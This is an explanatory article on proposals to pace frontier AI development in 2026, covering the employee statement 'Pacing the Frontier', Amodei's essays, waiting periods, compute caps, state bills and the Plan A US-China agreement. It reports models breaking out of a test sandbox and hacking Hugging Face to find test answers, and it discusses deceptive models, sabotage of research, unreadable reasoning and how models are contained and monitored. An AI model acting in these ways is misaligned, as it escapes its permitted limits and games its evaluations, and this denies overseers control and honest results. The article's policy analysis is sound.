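# Planning the Transition to Advanced AI Under Competitive Pressure

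## What planning the AI transition means, and what it is up against

Planning the AI transition means deciding in advance, through public and private institutions, how fast artificial intelligence advances, under what rules and who benefits. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. Anthropic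 and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The signatories admitted that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. The admission carries weight because some of them run these companies. We can infer less about ordinary staff from the signatures. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count in which the signatories make up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

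The signatories did not ask anyone to pause, or even to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they do not want a pause but would like the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also did not name the tools they had in mind or the conditions for using them. That vagueness let people with different views sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a prepared response to a panicked one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing critic of the companies,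 complained that the drafters should have openly mentioned an option to stop. thezvi agreed with Soares on the merits but judged that many people would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop".

The employees had reasons to raise the matter in 2026. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, now work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In April Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and in June it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 1 August OpenAI announced that its Astra model, then unreleased, had produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics. Developers' ability to control their models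 has not kept up with what the models can do. In July OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

The statement reflects a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors, which are then used to do the same. Engineers once did all of that work. As models take over more of it, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to understand one model before the next replaces it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this process had begun across the industry and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

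### Planning, and who would do it

Campaigners asked for planning well before the companies' own staff did. The best-known earlier attempt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. The letter argued that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with care in proportion to its importance, and that nobody was doing so. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce.

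More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but no pause followed. A year later, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) still described an "out-of-control and unregulated race". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had speculated that the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The 2026 signatories made much the same diagnosis, but unlike the 2023 campaigners, they ask for the mechanisms for a slowdown first and leave the date and length of any slowdown open.

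Planning the AI transition can leave companies and their customers to decide what is produced, in what quantities and at what prices, whereas in central economic planning a state authority makes those decisions. A government can plan how new drugs reach the public by requiring trials before they go on sale, without running the drug companies. Some measures are harder to distinguish from central planning. A government that rationed the chips for training AI would be controlling an input to production, and critics can fairly ask where such control would end.

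Nor does planning need a single planner. Decisions about AI fall at several levels, and people have already made or proposed some at each:

- A company decides whether to keep training its own models. OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported.
- An industry can agree on common standards. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that companies would fund and the federal government would oversee, and that would test models before release, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described.
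- A state or province can write safety duties into law. The lead sponsors of three US state laws on frontier AI pressed the case for such rules in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).
- A nation can keep a model off the market. In 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, according to Nolan.
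- Nations can make agreements with one another. US and Chinese delegations in Beijing discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, wrote Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

A company's decision binds only that company. Decisions made at each higher level bind more of the rivals who might otherwise move ahead, but they also need the consent of more parties who distrust one another.

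### Planning, prohibition and acceleration

People who favour planning expect great benefits from AI and think that much of the danger depends on how quickly and carelessly people develop it. They want development to leave time to test models, fix their faults and adapt laws and institutions. They usually propose pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping them. The proposals range from the commitments in Amodei's essay to Plan A, in which forecasters at the AI Futures Project set out a US-China slowdown that would delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) until 2040. Many planners are unsure whether a slowdown will be necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, wrote that he does not know whether one will be, and that it would be negligent to have no plan for carrying one out.

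People who favour prohibition think slowing down does not go far enough. They argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so building one more slowly would still end in disaster. They want a ban on building AI above some level of capability, either permanently or until stated conditions hold. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories, who included Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of left and right, the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Soares compares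 AI to a bridge that the authorities would close at once if engineers disagreed about whether it had a small or a large chance of killing everyone on it.

Acceleration is the policy of letting AI advance as fast as competition drives it, with few or no rules written specially for AI. Its supporters think that people will die during a delay from diseases AI might cure, and that a country that slows down will let a rival shape the future. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He and his allies regard warnings about AI as overblown or self-serving and want minimal regulation so that the United States keeps its lead (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country's biggest AI risk is China getting ahead (Seth,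 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Another argument for acceleration is that tight control would leave AI in the hands of a few companies and officials. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta share this fear, and both want powerful models to spread widely.

Many people hold mixtures of these views. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long promoted acceleration, but he also wants the government to be able to slow AI if it must. Bessent told an interviewer that alarm without solutions is not leadership, yet he also announced that the United States would propose a warning system for AI incidents with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The administration rejects a slowdown, but it suspended Anthropic's models. The writer Robin Sloan joined a march in San Francisco whose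 organisers wanted each lab's chief executive to promise to pause if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same.

### The pressure to keep going

The marchers attached that condition because of competitive pressure, the disadvantage a company or country faces when it holds back and its rivals do not. A company that delays a model may lose customers, researchers and investors to one that does not, and a lot of money is at stake. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on the AI story. Countries fear falling behind strategically. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, and its makers released it with open weights, so anyone can download and modify it. This gave American officials who already worried about losing their lead another reason not to give up any of it voluntarily.

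Axios likened the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both be better off if both showed restraint, but each gains by abandoning it whatever the other does, so both abandon it. Whether AI development has this structure is a question for formal models of races, and the answer depends on how much each side would lose in a disaster that harmed both winner and loser. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the statement, doubts in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that there is a race to win. He asks what the finish line would be, and what experience anyone has of controlling something far more intelligent than themselves.

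The prisoner's dilemma explains why a promise to slow down is fragile. Defection means breaking an agreement, or refusing to hold back at all, to gain on those who hold back. Recursive self-improvement makes defection more tempting. If a better model speeds up the building of the next one, a defector's lead of a few months could keep growing, and the others might never catch up.

The usual answer is verification, the ways parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Much of the discussion centres on compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Outsiders can't see an algorithm, but a frontier training run needs many advanced chips. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute suggested limiting the computation used in a single training run, saying that most researchers considered it a good proxy for a model's power. Openness can also help. O'Callahan points out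 that the leading Chinese companies publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. He thinks Americans can check on China more easily than China can check on them. However, outsiders can't tell from published models whether a company is keeping a better one to itself.

### Three meanings of "feasible"

People who call planning infeasible may mean that it is technically impossible, that it is politically unachievable, or that it would collapse after it began. Different evidence bears on each claim.

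A plan is technically possible if people know how to measure what they want to limit, how to limit it, and how to catch cheats. The July signatories themselves say the tools for a joint slowdown do not yet exist, though some components do. MIRI researchers have reported that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced bit for bit when the operator discloses enough about how it ran. An inspector could in principle repeat a sample of a company's work and compare the results. That is still a long way from a working inspection system in two rival countries.

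A plan is politically attainable if the people whose consent it needs would give it in time. The signs in late 2026 are mixed, and worst where consent matters most. Trump has refused, and Garekar found Congress divided and inactive. China called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. But Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the employees in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders cited them in a letter to the heads of AI companies. Public opinion may be further along than government. A reader's comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites a poll in which 64% wanted no superhuman AI until someone proves it safe, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. However, the poll doesn't show that people would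 accept the large sacrifices a slowdown would require.

Once begun, a plan is stable if the parties keep to it even when one of them could gain by defecting. Stability depends a good deal on how long the plan lasts. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up, but this argument does not apply to a slowdown lasting years. Stability also depends on how soon the other parties would discover a breach and what they could do about it.

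A plan can pass one of these tests and fail another. The pause proposed in 2023 looked technically manageable, since only a handful of companies could train such models and the amount of computation gave a rough threshold, but it never came close to having enough political support. A chief executive can pause one company's training tomorrow, but competition will make the pause harder to sustain each month. The tests also affect one another, because a government that expects an agreement to collapse has little reason to sign it. The common objection to planning, that whoever slows down loses, applies most directly to a company or country acting alone. It applies to a joint slowdown only if the parties could not check one another, or if some of them would gain by cheating even if the others found out.

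## Slowing the pace through company commitments and national law

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed a plan for slowing AI development that starts with a commitment one company can make by itself. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and democratic governments would try to get authoritarian governments to join. Amodei added that these steps need not happen strictly in that order and that some may be much harder than others. Companies would take enough time over each model to make it safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

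A company can commit on its own to admitting embedded evaluators. These evaluators come from an outside body, such as the testing organisation METR, and work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. They also help judge alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators at once and asked governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

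Evaluators would let rivals verify one another's promises. Companies in democratic countries could then set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some useful agreements are legally difficult and will need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement to delay new models can resemble that kind of deal.

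The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments where possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. In Part 2, Amodei names China and adds that the United States should maintain its export controls in the meantime. These aims are in tension, since Washington would be asking Beijing for restraint while withholding technology from it. But the controls also protect the American lead, without which American companies could not slow down for long.

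### Why slow down now, and why not stop

Amodei thinks talk of a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers very little about the dangers of later models. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

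Amodei gives two reasons for urgency: the onset of recursive self-improvement and the July break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he does not treat the break-in as one company's failure.

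Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position rests on the view that careful developers and governments can make the risk of disaster very small, and he rejects the idea that this risk is fixed.

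In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disputes how much time that would take. He does not think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than the American lead over China allows, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international deal. If he is right, Amodei's domestic measures can only provide time to arrange a larger measure, such as an international deal.

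### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei outlined what a US law on frontier AI should contain. A law can put the cost of a precaution on every rival at once, and each of his five principles does this in a different way:

- Risk assessment: companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. A company that skips this work now saves time and avoids embarrassment. Under the law it would be committing a violation.
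- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. A careless company could no longer win customers by launching while a careful one was still testing.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them. Each could then hold back with less fear that the others were only pretending to.
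- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a company could not put its newest model straight to work on the next one. This limits the most dangerous advantage a rival could gain, a lead that feeds on itself.
- Pacing tied to safety: Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. A company that neglected safety to move faster would have to stop and catch up.

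These rules would bind only companies within reach of American law and would give officials wide discretion. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block but expects the judgements to be disputed, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. He still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

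### The waiting period

Companies have long used AI for small parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants to allow such uses while keeping companies away from recursive self-improvement with no human involvement or understanding. He proposes a waiting period, which other writers call a deployment lag. A company that produces a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

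Suppose a rule bars companies from using a new model for AI research until 60 days after its training ends. If a company finishes training a model on 1 March, its researchers must work on the next model with older AI until the end of April. How much this hinders them depends on how fast AI is improving. If the usefulness of AI in research doubles every 180 days, a model 60 days old is about 79% as useful as the newest one. If it doubles every 30 days, the older model is only 25% as useful. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow, but its effect grows as models improve their successors faster.

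Lifland and his colleagues estimate from a model that a period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment for each new model that "advances the frontier". If that version applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the forecasters would expect it to delay the first milestone by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks.

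The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls this assumption generous. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might escape it through a series of small upgrades. The figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high, so they are most useful as a guide to scale. Two months matters a great deal to a company acting alone, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is very little time if making superintelligence safe takes many years.

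In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a longer wait, in which companies would do research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also delay a model's opportunity to sabotage AI research or shape its successor to its own ends. The public would probably get each model before its developer used it for research, so outsiders would have a chance to notice problems. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to change little.

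Auditors would have to check what companies do with each new model. They would need to tell AI research apart from permitted work such as testing, and to know about all of a company's chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, so Lifland wants audited reports of compute use before almost any other rule.

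### Caps on research compute

Once companies report how they use their chips, a government could limit the share that goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job it runs, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an auditor to verify. In the paper's example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. With pacing, the research share falls to about a fifth and the customer share rises to about half.

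On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the phase of rapid self-improvement, by a year. That is much longer than the delay from Amodei's waiting period, but a 15% cap is also far harsher than a wait of two or three months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo found caps similarly good or slightly better than waiting periods, though they would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does most of the research.

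The strength of a cap depends on how much progress comes from chips and how much from the people and models doing the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes the work of AI. On this formula, halving research compute while labour stays the same cuts the rate of progress by about 27%. The real cut would be larger, because AI labour also runs on chips. METR had attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the past year to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below 50% after allowing for the extra compute a company would add to make use of its faster researchers. If so, a rule that restricts only the use of new models leaves a major cause of the acceleration untouched.

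Any cap on capabilities research is hard to apply because much research improves both safety and capabilities, and companies have an incentive to label their work as safety. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would require companies to devote, for example, 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish. A company that did capabilities research within the published share would be funding work that its competitors could use for free. However, companies might keep their best algorithms out of published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to frontier models.

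The economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) raises a different doubt about caps, suggesting that they could disappoint if the freed chips went mainly to customers. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses it to compare taking extra compute for safety from capabilities research with taking it from customers. In his baseline, taking it from customers and using it early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. That comes within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research. The findings depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured well.

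### Release only after a safety case

Caps and waiting periods apply to safe and dangerous projects alike, so some people in the industry prefer a rule based on how dangerous a project is. A company would have to present a safety case, an argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and halt development if outside auditors were unconvinced. Amodei's fifth principle tends toward this approach.

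In its August proposal, the AI Futures Project considers a ceiling on risk the best eventual system, with a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer designs, even if those were less efficient, and to withdraw a model they caught misbehaving. They could also move ahead when they had good evidence of safety. The project warns that such a system needs competent assessors and time to prepare.

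By the end of November, one of its writers was arguing that it was too early to rely on safety cases. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than the driver expects. A company can also cause harm without deploying anything, if thieves steal its methods. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects that when there is heavy pressure to continue, auditors will approve dangerous models, which would then have official endorsement.

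Westover would start with cruder limits, such as a six-month waiting period or a cap on research compute, and develop the science of risk assessment meanwhile. Crude limits also work better between rivals, because everyone can see whether a company has slowed down today, whereas a promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe. But crude limits will also hold back some harmless work, and Westover's case depends on the view that the incidents of 2026 already show that full speed is unsafe.

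### How much time one country can buy

American rules would leave Chinese companies free to continue. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at about 4 to 8 months in August, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms, so slower American progress would slow them as well. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is in computing power, at about nine to one. A country with far more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, and could speed up again if its rival came close. The United States therefore seems able to slow down for a limited time without losing its lead, provided it keeps its advantage in chips and prevents theft. Neither argument supports slowing down alone for many years.

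### State laws, federal law and the companies

On 3 September 2026, shortly before Amodei's first essay, five sponsors of state AI safety laws, from New York, Illinois and California, called on all frontier labs to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, without waiting for Washington. In their statement, published by the New York State Assembly, they proposed that the labs negotiate the framework together and that third parties be able to verify it independently. They turned to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not offer the framework as a substitute for legislation. They did not say what limits it should contain or what should happen to a lab that refused to join.

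Congress could help or block such efforts. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Its supporters usually argue that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. In 2025 they tried to block state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones, and Amodei publicly opposed them. He now says a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states remain free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI legislation.

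Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He would accept federal preemption for ordinary questions such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety. On frontier AI, he would accept at most a narrow override of state rules on matters the federal law itself covers.

California Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 8 December 2026. From April 2027, the bill would impose a cap on research compute and a waiting period on developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it but find serious gaps. The bill exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller models, which keep getting better. Independent verification would start only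 in October 2028, and the bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. A federal ceiling on state rules could void the bill even if these gaps were fixed.

### Racing in order to set an example

Anthropic competes at the frontier while asking everyone to slow down. Amodei defends this as a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and puts pressure on others to copy them. His main evidence comes from hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few people give them this reason. He reports sometimes seeing similar effects among customers and in the media.

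He admits that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the added influence doesn't justify the acceleration. In his view, Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. Since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz sees less reason for it to lead.

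A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) uses illustrative numbers to argue that a careful company should stay in the race. If things have an 80% chance of going well when the careful company reaches advanced AI first, and 60% when another does, dropping out makes matters worse. This comparison leaves out the effect that Mowshowitz objects to. If the careful company's presence makes everyone hurry, it may lower both percentages. Amodei's hiring stories show that rivals copy some practices, but not that the copying makes up for the extra speed.

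*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the companies decide. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. He argues that even a sincere chief executive should not hold so much power over the pace. Amodei's proposed law would give outsiders some of that power by letting an agency lengthen the waiting period and the government block a model. Until such a law passes, Anthropic decides which of its models the 14-day wait covers and whether to keep the wait.

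## An international agreement on pace: the Plan A proposal

The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped work on frontier models. If making superintelligence safe will take longer than that, China would need to slow down too. The most detailed plan for a joint slowdown is the group's *AI 2040*, which it released on 9 July 2026 and usually calls Plan A. It is a year-by-year story covering 2027 to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on matters such as inspection and economic growth. Thomas Larsen led the project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group, supplied many of the ideas and has explained them in several interviews.

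The team's previous story, *AI 2027*, was a forecast in which companies race to superintelligence and the result is disastrous. Plan A instead recommends what governments should do, then predicts what would follow if they did it. In Plan A's story, companies would build superintelligence in about 2030 without an agreement, and the agreement delays it until 2040.

### Counting the chips and stopping the training

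In the story, AI dominates the 2028 US election. The following year, the president offers China an agreement, and China accepts. Neither government trusts the other, so Plan A aims for terms that each side could check for itself.

Both governments begin with an inventory. Companies that own large numbers of AI chips declare them, as do the suppliers that made and sold them, so analysts can compare the two sets of records. In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the requirement first applies to companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at a cost of about $100 million. Within a year the inventory covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100s. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites. About 1% of sales remain untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers. Satellite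 images later reveal half of these chips in data centres, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

While the count goes on, all new training runs stop. Companies may still run their existing models for customers (inference). Each side fits devices to the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training new models. This halt is crude, but it gives the two governments time to prepare better methods of inspection. By the end of 2029, most other countries have joined.

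The governments also take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, only a few factories can make them, and the factories making the most advanced ones depend on machines from a single Dutch company. The US and China tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends auditors to the factories to check that they comply. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) presents this as a tightening of existing export controls, except that China would share in the auditing. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, wrote parts of the scenario but is not credited as an author.

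The two countries then move their chips, old and new, into licensed data centres that both can inspect. Permanent monitoring equipment would show each government what the other's chips were doing. Alexander expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, put the cost of the first devices at several billion dollars, and the later cost at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. Both are small by the industry's standards. Large-scale training cannot safely resume until the inspectors have the equipment, so any delay in developing it lengthens the halt.

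### Publishing the methods but keeping the models

Research resumes in 2030 under a rule called total research transparency. Companies must publish nearly everything about how they develop models, including their code, experiments and training runs, almost as soon as the work happens. They do not publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards, and a covert project could use the model to speed up its own research.

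The rule depends on separating two kinds of data centre. Inference centres serve customers, whose conversations stay private. Operators limit the connections between chips in these centres, which makes training there extremely inefficient. Research centres train models and run experiments, and their activity is public. A research centre could send out no more than about a megabyte of data per second, very little for such a facility, and all of it would go into a public database. Members of the public could rent chips inside and study unfinished models with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

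Kokotajlo gave several reasons for this openness in an August interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Both governments could see whether a company was breaking the rules. Outside scientists could investigate why a model had misbehaved right away, whereas after the July break-in at Hugging Face they had to wait for the model's maker to release the details. Regulators are few, may lack expertise and can fall under the influence of the companies they regulate, so he wants many other people to see the same evidence. Openness would also make it hard to secretly train a popular chatbot to promote its owner's politics.

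Publishing research also changes what a company gains from it. Many models now write out their reasoning in words before they act, which helps people notice bad intentions. A company might find that models work better when they reason in a form nobody can read. Today it has a motive to switch, because it would gain an advantage and rivals might switch anyway. Under total research transparency, rivals would see the new method at once and could copy it, so the company would give up a safety measure without gaining a lead.

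The drawback of publishing research is that covert projects can read it too. Plan A estimates, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under total transparency. If researchers worked behind a security barrier and released only edited reports, about 47% would leak. If the researchers could not leave the site or communicate with anyone outside, the figure would fall to about 14%. Plan A still favours openness because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than covert projects. It would restrict the search for new algorithms so that there was less to leak.

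In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader thought this restriction far too weak. He feared that researchers would discover and publish a way to run superintelligence on hardware too modest for chip inspectors to detect, and he wanted the law to stop them from sharing advances at all. Kokotajlo replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter measures if governments would support them. Another participant pointed out a problem with secrecy. If Chinese and American officials both watched the discovery of such a method, each government could use it without the other knowing. The plan is limited because chip inspections work only while dangerous AI needs a great many chips, and neither openness nor secrecy can guarantee that it always will.

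### Raising the limit together

From 2030, the agreement caps how capable models may be. The US and China raise the cap together and by the same amount, once they have evidence that the next step is safe. The existing companies still train and sell the models, and customers around the world can use them. Kokotajlo wants capability to increase gradually through the range of human ability, with stops along the way. He told Lawfare that people misread the plan when they imagine a long pause followed by a rush in 2040.

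Plan A would have governments hold back algorithmic progress so that most of the improvement in AI comes from using more chips, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. Participants in the online discussion proposed the opposite, restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve. One guessed that this could provide 15 to 30 years on its own. It would leave less compute to misuse, but better algorithms would make each chip, including every hidden one, steadily more useful.

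In the scenario, AI matches the best human experts in every field in 2035, and both countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. These models are faster and cheaper than people, and companies can run enormous numbers of them. For the next few years, the models do most of the alignment research.

Nobody can yet be sure that the models are trustworthy, so at first their safety depends mainly on containment. The models run in heavily guarded data centres, where models from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Testers try to break the safeguards, sometimes using models that pretend to be hostile. Guards search people entering or leaving for storage devices. Plan A would stop development before superintelligence because its authors think these measures could contain a system about as able as a human genius but not a superintelligent one.

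Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers alone probably could not solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve it in a few years. A deceptive model could produce alignment research that looked sound but contained hidden faults, so early work would have to focus on making the AI researchers trustworthy.

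In the story, alignment becomes a mature science in 2038 and regulators begin to trust AI models in 2039. In 2040, governments give the models the power to prevent coups and nuclear war, while elected and other human leaders continue to make ordinary policy. The models then move carefully towards superintelligence. The agreement does not require this timeline. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

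### Why the authors would not go slower

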